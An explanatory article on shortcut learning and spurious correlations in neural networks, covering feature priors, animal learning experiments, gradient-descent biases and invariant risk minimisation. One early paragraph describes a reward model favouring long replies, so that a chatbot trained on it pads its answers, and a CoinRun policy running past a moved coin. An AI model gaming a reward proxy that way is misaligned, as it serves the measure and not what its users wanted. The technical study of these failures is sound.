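# Restricting which features a neural network may use, as a guard against spurious correlations

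## Terms and the basic idea

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. It is usually trained by gradient descent, which changes the weights in many small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the ones its designers want. The loss doesn't depend on which properties of the input led to an output, so a network can do well in training by relying on properties that nobody intended it to use. Research on restricting features tries to limit in advance which properties the network may use.

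In the standard example of a spurious correlation, a classifier (a model that assigns each input to a category) can label most photographs of cows correctly by detecting grass, because cows mostly stand on grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many failures of this type under the name "shortcut learning". Its examples include networks that recognise cows on pasture but miss them on a beach, and a network that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Another is a pneumonia detector that worked well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

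The problem affects reward models and policies as well as image models. A reward model is a network trained on human or AI preferences to score outputs, and its scores are then used to train another model. If people who compare pairs of chatbot replies tend to prefer the more thorough one, and thorough replies tend to be long, a reward model can reproduce most of their choices by giving longer replies higher scores. Training a chatbot on those scores then rewards it for padding its replies. A policy is a model that chooses actions. The term includes language models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards models for what they do. In CoinRun, a platform video game used in research, a policy trained only on levels with the coin at the far right can collect it every time by running right. If researchers then move the coin, the policy may run past it to the far right of the level.

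A feature is a property of the input that a model can compute and base its output on, such as an object's shape or a reply's length. Core features are those the designer intends the output to depend on, which in these cases are the cow, the quality of the reply, and the position of the coin. A spurious feature predicts the label or reward in training, but not through the intended relation, so it may stop being predictive on other data. Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the task. Grass, for example, is spurious for a cow detector but core for a model that maps pasture. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature and does well on data like the training data.

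A classifier can rely on a shortcut and still have high average accuracy. Suppose a test set of 1,000 photographs has 475 cows on grass, 475 camels on sand, 25 cows on sand and 25 camels on grass. A classifier that uses only the ground gets 950 right, or 95%, and the other 50 wrong. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across all combinations of label and spurious feature, which is zero in this example.

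### Many functions fit the same data

Geirhos and colleagues illustrated the problem of spurious correlations with a small example. They trained a fully connected three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when they removed the link between location and category, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing.

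At least three rules separate the stars from the moons in the training pictures. A network could use the object's shape, its location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three rules also work on new pictures from the same source, so only a test on systematically different pictures can tell them apart, and a network has no such pictures during training. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that a network cannot infer from the training data which solution its designers intended. They add that making a dataset larger does not by itself solve the problem, because large datasets also contain systematic biases.

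The point has a compact formal version. Write D for the training data and f for any function that the network could compute under some setting of its weights. Let P(f) be the learner's prior, the weight it gives to f before it has seen any data. Bayes' rule then gives the weight after training:

P(f | D) ∝ P(D | f) · P(f)

If two functions f and g fit the data equally well, then P(D | f) = P(D | g), so the ratio of their weights after training is P(f)/P(g), the same as before training. More data of the same type does not change this ratio. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one of several rules that fit its data equally well, and P(f) represents the combined bias from the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure. The formula models the situation rather than the network's actual computation, since nobody writes down P(f) for a real network and gradient descent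 does not literally carry out Bayes' rule. But real networks do have strong preferences among functions that fit, including a preference for simple functions.

A feature prior is an inductive bias that favours or forbids particular features, whether the designer sets it through the inputs, the architecture, the loss, the data or edits to the network. Let U(f) measure how much f depends on forbidden features, meaning how far its output moves when a forbidden feature changes and the rest of the input stays as it was. (Correlation is not enough. A perfect cow detector also fires mostly on grassy pictures, because that is where the cows are.) A feature prior then replaces P(f) with

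P_λ(f) ∝ P(f) · exp(−λ · U(f))

where λ sets the strength of the restriction. Some invented numbers for the stars and moons show it at work. Let the default prior give the location rule a weight of 0.7, the pixel-count rule 0.2 and the shape rule 0.1. Set U to 1 for a forbidden rule and 0 for a permitted one, and set λ to 3, so that a forbidden rule keeps about a twentieth of its weight. If the designer forbids both location and pixel count, the shape rule ends up with 69% of the total. If the designer thinks only of location, the pixel count takes first place with 60%, against 30% for shape. The restriction has done exactly what it was told to do, and the network still uses a shortcut.

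With a finite λ, the restriction is soft. It discourages the network from using a feature, often through a penalty added to the loss. A hard restriction makes the feature unavailable, which corresponds to letting λ grow without limit. One way to impose a hard restriction is to crop the background out of every cow picture. Another is to choose an architecture that cannot use the feature. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors at every position in the image, could not by design have taken the location shortcut in their example.

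The choice between a hard and a soft restriction matters most when the spurious feature fits the training data better than the core feature does, as when the cows are small and blurred but the grass is clear. The data term then no longer cancels when the two rules are compared. Under Bayes' rule, the grass rule's advantage grows with every further example while the penalty stays fixed, so enough data will outweigh a soft restriction. This is useful if the designer was wrong about the feature, but if the designer was right, the restriction fails to prevent the error it was meant to prevent. No amount of data can correct a mistaken hard restriction.

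### Taste, light and noise

Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story about laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were in fact smelling the paint, since rats have crude colour vision at best. But animals also have built-in restrictions on what they will learn from. The best-known demonstration is an experiment on thirsty rats by Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*.

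Each time a rat licked a drinking spout, it got flavoured water and set off a light and a noise. The experimenters then made some rats ill, using radiation or lithium, and shocked the feet of others. The taste, light and noise all predicted the illness or shock equally well. Later the experimenters tested the taste and the "bright, noisy water" separately. The rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the reverse.

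The sick rats avoided the taste, while the rats in pain avoided the light and noise. Neither a more noticeable cue nor a stronger punishment explains this reversal. If tastes had simply been more noticeable than lights, both groups would have avoided the taste. If illness had simply been the stronger punishment, the sick rats would have avoided every cue more. The rats' data could not separate the cues, so the difference came from a prior assumption that taste can explain illness and that light and noise can explain pain. In the notation above, the prior covers pairs of cue and outcome, so no cue is good or bad in itself.

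Garcia (1981), in *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe*, recalled that several journals rejected the paper. Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, points out that the experiment had no control groups. Textbooks tend not to mention this flaw. Shock might make a rat warier of any light or noise for a while, and illness might make it warier of any flavour, even if it had learned no link between cue and outcome. Domjan and his student Van Miller found that such short-lived effects do exist.

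They then ruled these out as the explanation in a 1981 experiment. Each rat had one training trial with either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, followed by lithium to make it ill, a shock, or a harmless saline injection. The next day, the rats that had received lithium got the shock and those that had been shocked got lithium, so every conditioned rat had experienced both. In the test, rats almost stopped drinking when the spout produced a light that had been paired with shock or a taste that had been paired with illness. They showed no sign of having learned the two crossed pairings, light with illness and taste with shock. Later work found the same selectivity in one-day-old rat pups, using the feel of a cardboard surface in place of the light, so the bias is unlikely to come from the animals' own experience.

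Domjan counts fewer than a dozen studies with the complete design, which is remarkably few for such a famous effect, and most of the controlled ones come from his own laboratory. He also mentions that rats can learn to avoid a taste paired with shock under quite different conditions. So the restriction looks soft, though it is strong enough to seem hard after a single trial.

Evolution is the likely source of an animal's bias toward learning some associations more readily than others. Dunlap and Stephens (2014) tested this idea directly in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, pairing an unpleasant taste with a colour or an odour over dozens of generations of fruit flies. According to the review *Origins of Knowledge*, the results supported the hypothesis that the reliability of a cue in a species' past shapes what the species learns readily. A designer who writes a feature prior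 for a neural network has to specify by hand which cues are reliable.

### A semantic bias in people

It is less certain whether people use general knowledge in the same way. In *A semantic bias for accurate predictive learning in multidimensional environments*, Prentis and Bakkour (2025) asked 100 participants to build robots. Each robot had two parts from four categories: heads, arms, bodies and antennas. Participants saw a target robot, chose two parts for a "builder" robot, watched what the builder produced, and earned a reward for each part that matched the target. Each builder part caused one part of the product. Because two parts always acted at once, participants also saw two spurious pairings on each trial, which were as regular on that trial as the causal ones.

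The causal links stayed within a category for half the participants (a head produced a head) and crossed categories for the rest (a head might produce an arm). Prentis and Bakkour then estimated how strongly the causal and spurious pairings each person had seen influenced their later choices. Causal pairings had more influence relative to spurious ones in the within-category group than in the cross-category group, by 0.875 on the scale of the regression (95% interval 0.187 to 1.588). The cross-category group's choices also depended more on how often they had seen a particular robot, as one would expect if they had learned whole combinations rather than separate causes.

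The interval is wide, and reviewers of the longer version, *Overcoming distortion in multidimensional predictive representation*, had serious reservations. One doubted that anyone comes to the lab believing that a robot's head determines the head of the robot it builds. On that reading, participants noticed a pattern during the task and had no prior bias. The same reviewer thought the sample was small and noted that, contrary to prediction, the two groups did not differ in the reward they earned or in the bias parameter of the fitted learning model. Another reviewer pointed out that about a quarter of the participants had failed to learn the task. In reply, the authors promised a new experiment to measure how related people judge the parts to be, and conceded that "semantic bias" may be the wrong name.

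The result hardest to reconcile with the theory is that the within-category group did no better on new combinations of parts, which is exactly where restricting features should help. Prentis and Bakkour's simulations suggest that the benefit would grow in more complicated environments, but the simulations have the bias built in, so they cannot show that people have it. The rat experiments are still a much stronger precedent.

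### When the forbidden cue is the true cause

A learner with a restriction of this type makes errors that an unrestricted learner would avoid. For example, one group of Miller and Domjan's rats became ill after a flash of light, which was the cue the experimenters had provided, but the rats learned nothing from it.

A more familiar example of a spurious correlation comes from medicine. *Ilene Bernstein and conditioned taste aversions in humans* (Roitman, 2022) describes how Bernstein offered children an unusual maple and black walnut ice cream shortly before chemotherapy that causes nausea. Weeks later, these children turned the ice cream down, while control patients ate it happily, including children who had eaten it before a chemotherapy that does not upset the stomach. The first group had associated the ice cream with nausea that the drug caused. *Development of food aversions during illness*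 (Bernstein, 1994) reports that people form strong aversions of this sort even when they are clearly aware that the food did not make them ill.

Training still pushes a restricted network to fit the labels, so when the true cause is unavailable, the network will tend to rely on whichever permitted feature comes closest to it. A feature that is spurious for most inputs can also be core for a few. For example, a reward model with no access to length cannot mark down a 900-word answer to somebody who asked for fifty words.

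## Why gradient training picks the spurious feature

A feature prior has to override preferences that gradient descent already has. The best known of these is simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simple functions of the input before complicated ones. A patch of green is simpler to detect than a cow, so a network with this bias will tend to find the grass first. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, followed the process through a whole training run, using a problem simple enough for exact analysis. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples.)

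### A shortcut in the XOR problem

Each input is a list of d numbers, x1 to xd, each either +1 or −1. The label is y = −x1·x2, which is +1 when x1 and x2 differ and −1 when they match. This function is known as XOR, for "exclusive or". The spurious feature is x3, which equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of cases. The remaining numbers are random noise. A smaller λ means a stronger spurious correlation and fewer counterexamples, which are cases where x3 differs from the label.

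Suppose λ is 0.1. The correlation between x3 and the label is the average of x3·y, which is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. Because x1 squared is always 1, x1·y equals −x2, which averages to zero. The same holds for x2, so neither x1 nor x2 is correlated with the label, although together they determine it completely.

The first steps of training depend mostly on correlations of this kind. The network has two layers. Each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise (ReLU). The second layer multiplies each neuron's output by a weight a and averages the results to give f(x). All the weights start small, so f(x) starts near zero, where the logistic loss, the standard loss for two-class problems, is roughly a constant minus y·f(x). Early training therefore lowers the loss by making f(x) correlate with the label. The gradient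 on a neuron's x3 weight is then about a·(½ − λ), or 0.4a in the example. The factor ½ − λ is half the correlation because a neuron is active on about half the inputs.

A linear model would get no gradient toward x1 or x2. A ReLU neuron does get one, but only from examples where x1 and x2 determine whether the neuron switches on. With d input features, these are only about 1/√d of the examples at the start of training, because the noise usually determines whether the neuron switches on. The first gradients therefore depend far more on x3 than on the XOR of x1 and x2, though not on x3 alone, and the gap widens as d grows.

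LaBonte and Muthukumar divide what happens next into phases. In a very short opening phase, each neuron's weight on x3 takes the same sign as its output weight. The x3 weights then grow exponentially until x3 alone determines the network's answer on almost any input. The XOR weights also grow exponentially during this phase, but they start about √d times smaller.

In the final phase, which takes up most of the run, x3 begins to suppress XOR. The margin, y·f(x), is positive when the network is right and large when it is confidently right. The logistic loss gives little weight to examples with large margins. Because of x3, most examples soon have large margins and almost stop changing the network. The counterexamples could still train it to compute XOR, but there are too few of them. The x3 weights are also now so large that x3 usually determines whether a neuron switches on, so x1 and x2 have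 little influence.

By the main theorem, when d is large, accuracy approaches 100% on the examples where x3 is right and zero on the counterexamples, with probability close to 1. Margalit Glasgow proved in 2024 that the same type of network learns XOR in about the same training time when there is no spurious feature. The theorem requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d, so counterexamples must become vanishingly rare as the inputs get longer. Only the final phase needs this condition, and x3 still dominates early on if λ is constant.

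With a constant λ, the later part of training may go differently. The x3 weights stop growing once the network's confidence in x3 matches x3's accuracy, which is 90% for λ = 0.1. The ordinary examples and the counterexamples then push the x3 weights equally hard in opposite directions, but both push the XOR weights up. In a simplified model with one neuron, the XOR weight then grows exponentially at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ) and eventually overtakes the x3 weight. The rate is about 0.40 for λ = 0.1 but 0.09 for λ = 0.01, so a network with a tenth as many counterexamples learns XOR roughly four times more slowly.

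The evidence for whole networks is preliminary. In the simulation that illustrates the phases, with 100 inputs and λ = 0.1, the XOR weights stay small. In simulations with a large enough λ, several neurons learn XOR after about 500 steps, and the network splits into subnetworks, so that neurons with a large XOR weight have a small x3 weight and vice versa. The x3 neurons never disappear. If larger networks also keep the two features in separate neurons, this would help explain why retraining only the last layer can reduce reliance on a shortcut.

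The analysis covers two-layer networks that see fresh data at every step, with one core feature and one spurious one.

### Max-margin bias

Simplicity bias cannot be the whole explanation. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that it describes early training but doesn't explain why a network doesn't switch to a more predictive feature later. They also built an example in which the shortcut and the more predictive feature are equally simple, and the network still relies on the shortcut.

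In Puli and colleagues' example, the label is again +1 or −1. One input is a perfect core feature, equal to the label itself. Another is a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time and is ten times as large (+10 or −10). The other 298 inputs are random noise. Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples, then tested it on data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, as might happen in another environment (data gathered under different conditions). The classifier could have been right every time by copying the core feature. After 50,000 passes through the data, its accuracy was 100% in training but less than 40% on the test. The training loss was around one billionth, so the optimiser had not failed to fit the training data.

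Many classifiers can fit the training data, and gradient descent leads to a particular one. When a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, the weights keep growing because the logistic loss never reaches zero. Their direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier, which gives every training example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. This classifier need not use the core feature.

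Consider an example with invented numbers, more lopsided than those in the experiment, in which there are 10 counterexamples and 3,000 noise inputs. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1 on it, so its sum of squared weights is 1. The shortcut is ten times as large, so a weight of 0.1 gives most examples a margin of 1 and adds only 0.01 to the sum. The counterexamples then have a margin of −1 and need another 2 to reach 1. With so many noise inputs, each example has an almost unique noise pattern. Small weights that match a counterexample's pattern can add 2 to its margin with a sum of squares of about 4/3,000, or about 0.013 for all ten. The total is about 0.02, far below 1, so the max-margin classifier uses the shortcut for most examples and memorises the rest.

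Puli and colleagues prove a general version of this. The shortcut contributes more than the core feature if counterexamples make up less than a tenth of a large training set, the noise has enough dimensions relative to the number of counterexamples, and the shortcut is large enough. Memorised noise doesn't help on new data, so accuracy on new counterexamples is then no better than chance. Earlier explanations often relied on the network having more weights than training examples, but this classifier had 300 weights and 1,000 examples.

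If the max-margin preference is the cause, changing it should help. A classifier that uses only a perfect core feature gives every example the same margin, while a shortcut gives counterexamples smaller margins than the rest. Puli and colleagues therefore tried losses that penalise large margins as well as small ones. One of these simply adds a multiple of f(x)² to the ordinary loss. They tested it on three standard datasets:

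- Waterbirds, where the task is to tell water birds from land birds and the background is the shortcut
- CelebA, where the task is to identify blond hair in photographs of celebrities and gender is the shortcut
- CivilComments, where the task is to identify toxic comments and mentions of demographic groups are the shortcut

The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 71% to 81% on Waterbirds, from 73% to 81% on CelebA and from 60% to 70% on CivilComments. These are averages over only two runs, and the CelebA baseline varied a lot between them.

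The gains fit the max-margin account, but they do not show that it explains most shortcut learning in large networks. The proof that equal margins force a linear classifier to use only the core feature applies only when the classifier has fewer weights than training examples. Large networks have far more weights than training examples, so many functions can give equal margins, including some that use the shortcut. The account also assumes that the core feature determines the label, so it does not cover cases where labels are noisy or the core feature is hard to see.

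### Predictivity and availability

Gradient training picks the shortcut in the linear example partly because Puli and colleagues made it ten times as large. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of advantage availability, which is how easily a model can extract a feature from the input. The paper distinguishes it from predictivity, which is how reliably the feature indicates the label. Grass in a cow photograph is less predictive than the cow but may be more available, since it covers more of the picture.

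To vary predictivity and availability separately, Hermann and colleagues generated data from two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut, each with a chosen predictivity. They made a feature more available by multiplying its contribution to the input, or less available by passing it through extra nonlinear layers that a model would have to undo. Because the two features were correlated, even the statistically optimal classifier might put some weight on the shortcut, so they counted a model's reliance on the shortcut as bias only where it exceeded that classifier's.

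When both features predicted the label 90% of the time, networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they preferred it even if it was less predictive. In one set of experiments, where the shortcut was 85% predictive and 64 times as strong in the input, deeper networks were more biased toward it. Networks with nonlinear neurons were more biased than linear ones.

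Hermann and colleagues found the same bias in images. They trained ResNet-18, a widely used image network, on pictures of a circle and a square, with the colour of each shape carrying one feature. The network was biased toward the larger shape even when that shape was less predictive. On Waterbirds, a more predictive background reduced accuracy on birds in the wrong setting much more than it would have for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on those birds. These last experiments are the most useful for writing a feature prior, because they show that a designer can weaken a shortcut without changing how well it predicts the label.

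Hermann and colleagues also used a standard approximation for very wide networks to derive how the two properties trade off. A two-layer ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a·μ, where a is its amplification and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. In their data, μ is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. The network therefore becomes more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's amplification is about 1.24 times the other's. The derivation gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size, since the difference between the two features first appears in a ninth derivative.

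Under the same theory, linear networks have no such bias, which seems to contradict Puli and colleagues. The difference is probably due to the set-ups. The theory averages over the whole data distribution, whereas Puli and colleagues' linear classifier was able to use the shortcut by memorising noise in a finite set of counterexamples. For their main comparison of linear and nonlinear networks, Hermann and colleagues used synthetic inputs with no spare noise dimensions to memorise.

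Availability is also harder to measure than the definition suggests. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a measure of a shortcut's availability rose when the shortcut's correlation with the label rose, so the measure partly reflected predictivity. It could also miss a shortcut that the network learned after another one. A designer who ranked features by such a score and forbade only the top one could leave the next shortcut in place.

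### Features that pretraining makes easy to extract

Developers usually pretrain a language model on a large body of text and then fine-tune it on a smaller dataset for a particular task. When fine-tuning starts, some features are already easy to read from the model's internal representations, so fine-tuning favors different features than training from random weights would.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, started from a puzzle about BERT, an early language model. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences contain the same words. In the training data, 90% of pairs with this kind of overlap were labeled "implies". Yet other researchers could recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations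 with over 90% accuracy, so the fine-tuned model wasn't using information that was available to it.

Lovering and colleagues proposed that whether a model uses a feature depends on the feature's extractability and the evidence in the fine-tuning data. Extractability is how easily a classifier can learn to detect the feature from the model's representations. They measured it by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's values to someone who already has the representations. A feature that a classifier learns quickly and accurately has a short description. They measured evidence as the share of training examples in which the spurious feature appeared without the core one.

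They first tested the idea on a small network, without pretraining, that classified sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the 200,000 training examples were counterexamples. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, which had a description more than a thousand times as long, the network kept making errors even with a large share of counterexamples. They then fine-tuned several language models on 20 datasets about grammar, with spurious features such as sentence length, and found statistically significant correlations in line with the hypothesis.

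Reinforcement learning seems to follow the same pattern. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews. A separate model scored the sentiment of each continuation. GPT-2 earned reward for positive text if the prompt had the core feature and for negative text otherwise. In one task, the core feature was a rating above 6 out of 10 at the start of the prompt, and the spurious feature was the word "review" beside the rating.

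The harder the core feature was to extract, the more counterexamples the policy needed to earn high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature. It needed none for the easiest core features, 5% counterexamples for the film-rating task, and 50% for a task called "whitespace_count". Even with 50%, the whitespace_count policy did badly on prompts that had both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt, because so few training prompts called for anything else.

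Results were mixed on prompts that had the core feature without the spurious one, a combination that never appeared in training. Cruz and colleagues also excluded runs in which the policy failed to earn high reward on prompts with neither feature. They tested only GPT-2 models, with one spurious feature at a time, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect's strength in current language models. It does show that the preference can persist when training uses rewards instead of labelled examples.

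### The effect of the learning rate

Ordinary training settings can shift the preference too. Puli and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on CelebA varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), a study of image classifiers, is the most extensive test of the learning rate.

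Researchers varied the learning rate on synthetic data, on altered versions of standard image datasets, and on CelebA and Waterbirds, using networks from small fully connected ones to a pretrained vision transformer. Higher rates consistently reduced reliance on the spurious feature, up to the point where training became unstable. With ResNet-18, a high learning rate matched or beat the other settings they tried, including batch size, momentum and weight penalties, on robustness and compressibility together. On ordinary image datasets with no planted shortcut, networks trained at higher rates also relied less on the background.

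Barsbey and colleagues propose that large steps make the network confident before it has learned the core feature, so it makes confident mistakes on counterexamples, which incur a high loss. For example, suppose a network follows the shortcut on a batch with nine ordinary examples for every counterexample. If its margins are 1 on ordinary examples and −1 on counterexamples, the counterexamples account for about a third of the total loss. If the margins are 5 and −5, they account for about 99%, so the next steps push the network strongly away from the shortcut. Across several datasets, counterexamples' peak share of the loss during training correlated strongly with final accuracy on data where the shortcut no longer worked.

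Puli and colleagues explain their own result in nearly the opposite way. They think high learning rates and weight decay make training unstable enough to stop the margins from growing. Both explanations could be right in their own settings, since Puli and colleagues used weight decay and stopped training early, while most networks in the later study trained to 100% accuracy without weight decay. But the two explanations give a designer little basis for predicting the effect in a new network, and Barsbey and colleagues say they are far from a complete explanation. Their experiments also cover only classification, so they give no direct evidence about reward models or policies trained by reinforcement learning.

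A high learning rate doesn't favor any particular feature either. If the proposed mechanism is right, it amplifies whatever counterexamples the data contain. One of the synthetic tasks was the stars-and-moons problem of Geirhos and colleagues, modified so that 10% of the training pictures had the object in the "wrong" place. The original had no such pictures, so there were no mistakes for a larger step to magnify.

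## What training data cannot settle

The counterexamples that a high learning rate amplifies are useful only if the spurious feature predicts the wrong label for most of them. Sometimes the core feature predicts the wrong label for just as many examples, and then the training data provides no way to distinguish the two features.

Consider a classifier that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays and has two features to choose from. Feature A is whether the lungs look cloudy. Feature B is whether the hospital used a portable scanner, as hospitals often do for patients too ill to move. A disagrees with the diagnosis in 20% of cases at each of two hospitals, while B disagrees in 10% of cases at Hospital 1 and 30% at Hospital 2. The hospitals are fictional, but the error rates come from an example by Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn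 Invariance?* With 500 scans from each hospital, and errors in A that are independent of errors in B, the counts are:

| Features that agree with the diagnosis | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 360 | 280 | 640 |
| Only A | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| Only B | 90 | 70 | 160 |
| Neither | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The separate columns show that B's reliability depends on the hospital, but in the pooled column A and B are interchangeable. The pooled counts would be exactly the same for two other hospitals where B was wrong 20% of the time at both, and A was wrong 10% of the time at one and 30% at the other. A learner that sees only pooled data has to treat both pairs of hospitals alike, so it will rely on the unstable feature for at least one pair.

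A doctor would still choose the lungs, but only because doctors know things about pneumonia that aren't in the table. In the notation of the first section, the rules "copy A" and "copy B" have the same P(D | f), so the choice between them depends on the prior.

The problem also arises when one feature predicts the label better than the other. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one feature agrees with the label 75% of the time in the pooled data and the other 85%. The 75% feature could be stable while the other's agreement varies between 80% and 90%, or the 85% feature could be stable while the other's varies between 70% and 80%. The pooled data are identical in both cases, so a rule that always trusts the better predictor, or always distrusts it, fails in one of them.

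Lin and colleagues define the core features as the direct causes of the label. They prove that for any process that generates pooled data with core and spurious features, another process generates exactly the same distribution of inputs and labels but has different core features, at least one of which was spurious in the original process. Because this result applies to the whole distribution rather than a sample from it, collecting more pooled data does not help identify the core features. A restriction has to add information from outside the input-label pairs, such as a list of permitted features or a record of where each example came from.

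### Invariant risk minimisation

Many datasets initially record where each example came from. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out that researchers usually shuffle their data before training, which destroys the information about which correlations are stable across sources. The paper's method, IRM, keeps data from different sources, or environments, separate and looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them.

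IRM splits a model into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. It minimises the total loss on condition that the same w is the best possible classifier for Φ in every environment. This condition is hard to enforce directly, so the practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ make the whole prediction, reduces w to a single multiplier fixed at 1, and minimises

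Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (∂Rₑ(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ]

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. The derivative measures whether the loss in that environment would fall if the model's outputs were all slightly larger or slightly smaller.

Suppose the diagnosis and both features are coded as +1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared error. On the pooled scans, the best model that uses only B outputs 0.6 times B. But the best multiple is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 at Hospital 1 and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 at Hospital 2. The derivative is therefore −0.12 at Hospital 1 and +0.12 at Hospital 2, so the penalty is positive at both. A model that outputs 0.6 times A has the same pooled loss but no penalty, because 0.6 is the best multiple at each hospital. The environment labels therefore make it possible to choose between two models with equal pooled loss. A model that combined A and B would have a lower pooled loss than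 either, so λ must be large enough for the penalty to outweigh that advantage.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a random 25% of the labels are wrong, so a model that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Colour disagrees with the label in 20% of cases in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test. Ordinary training, which minimises the average loss on the pooled data, reached 87.4% accuracy in training but only 17.1% in the test. IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. A model trained on grey digits, which could not use colour, reached 73.0% in the test.

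IRM treats "core" and "stable" as the same thing, but a feature can be one without being the other. For example, if every hospital used portable scanners for the same share of its sick patients, B would pass IRM's test as easily as A.

### Why IRM often did no better than ordinary training

IRM's success on Colored MNIST did not carry over to broader tests. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by two of IRM's four inventors, introduced a benchmark called DomainBed and compared ordinary training with eight alternatives under the same conditions. Carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat them overall. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) lists average accuracy over six of the datasets as 70.9% for ordinary training and 70.6% for IRM. On DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST, IRM was ahead by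 only half a point. *ERM++* (2023) reported that, with still better tuning, ordinary training beat all the recent specialised methods on the benchmark.

Part of the difficulty is choosing settings such as λ. A designer who chooses them by accuracy on data like the training data, where the shortcut still works, will tend to favour a weak penalty. In the DomainBed study, a different way of choosing settings lowered the average accuracy of ordinary training from 67.0% to 63.8%, a larger change than most of the gaps between methods.

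IRM may also need more environments than most datasets have. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed a model in which the core features have a fixed relation to the label and the spurious features have a different average in each environment. If the input is a linear mixture of these features, IRM's best solution uses only the core features exactly when there are more environments than spurious dimensions.

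With fewer environments, IRM can combine unstable features into one that looks stable. Suppose one spurious feature has strength 1 in the first environment and 3 in the second, while another has 3 and 1. Their sum has strength 4 in both, so it passes the test. IRM favors including it because it also improves the predictions. But in a third environment, the sum could have any strength.

Nonlinear networks can satisfy the objective in another way. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that ignores the spurious features on inputs close to the training environments and uses them everywhere else. Hardly any training examples fall outside the regions where the model ignores those features, so the penalty is almost zero. In a sufficiently different environment, the model behaves like an ordinarily trained one, and if the spurious correlations reverse there, its accuracy can fall almost to zero.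 The proof shows that the objective allows such a model, but not that gradient descent would find it.

IRMv1's check is also weaker than the original condition. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) studied a case with two binary features, much like the hospital example. The core feature is wrong 10% of the time in both training environments, while the spurious one is wrong 20% of the time in one and 25% in the other. In a test where the spurious feature is wrong 90% of the time, the squared-error loss is 0.18 for the exact form of IRM, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the form that IRMv1 approximates. That last form checks only whether the outputs have the right overall scale, so overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others. This failure occurs even with unlimited data. With limited data, chance differences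 between environments can also make a core feature look unstable.

Large networks also weaken the penalty. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that IRM performs poorly with large networks largely because they overfit. A network that has memorised its training set has almost no loss in any training environment, so adjusting its outputs could barely reduce the loss. The penalty is therefore close to zero, whichever features the network uses.

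### Inferring the environments

Most datasets don't come with environment labels, so several methods try to recover them. A well-known one is EIIL, from *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021). It first trains a reference model in the ordinary way. It then divides the training examples into two groups to make IRM's penalty for that model as large as possible. Finally, it trains a new model with an invariant learning method, using the two groups as environments.

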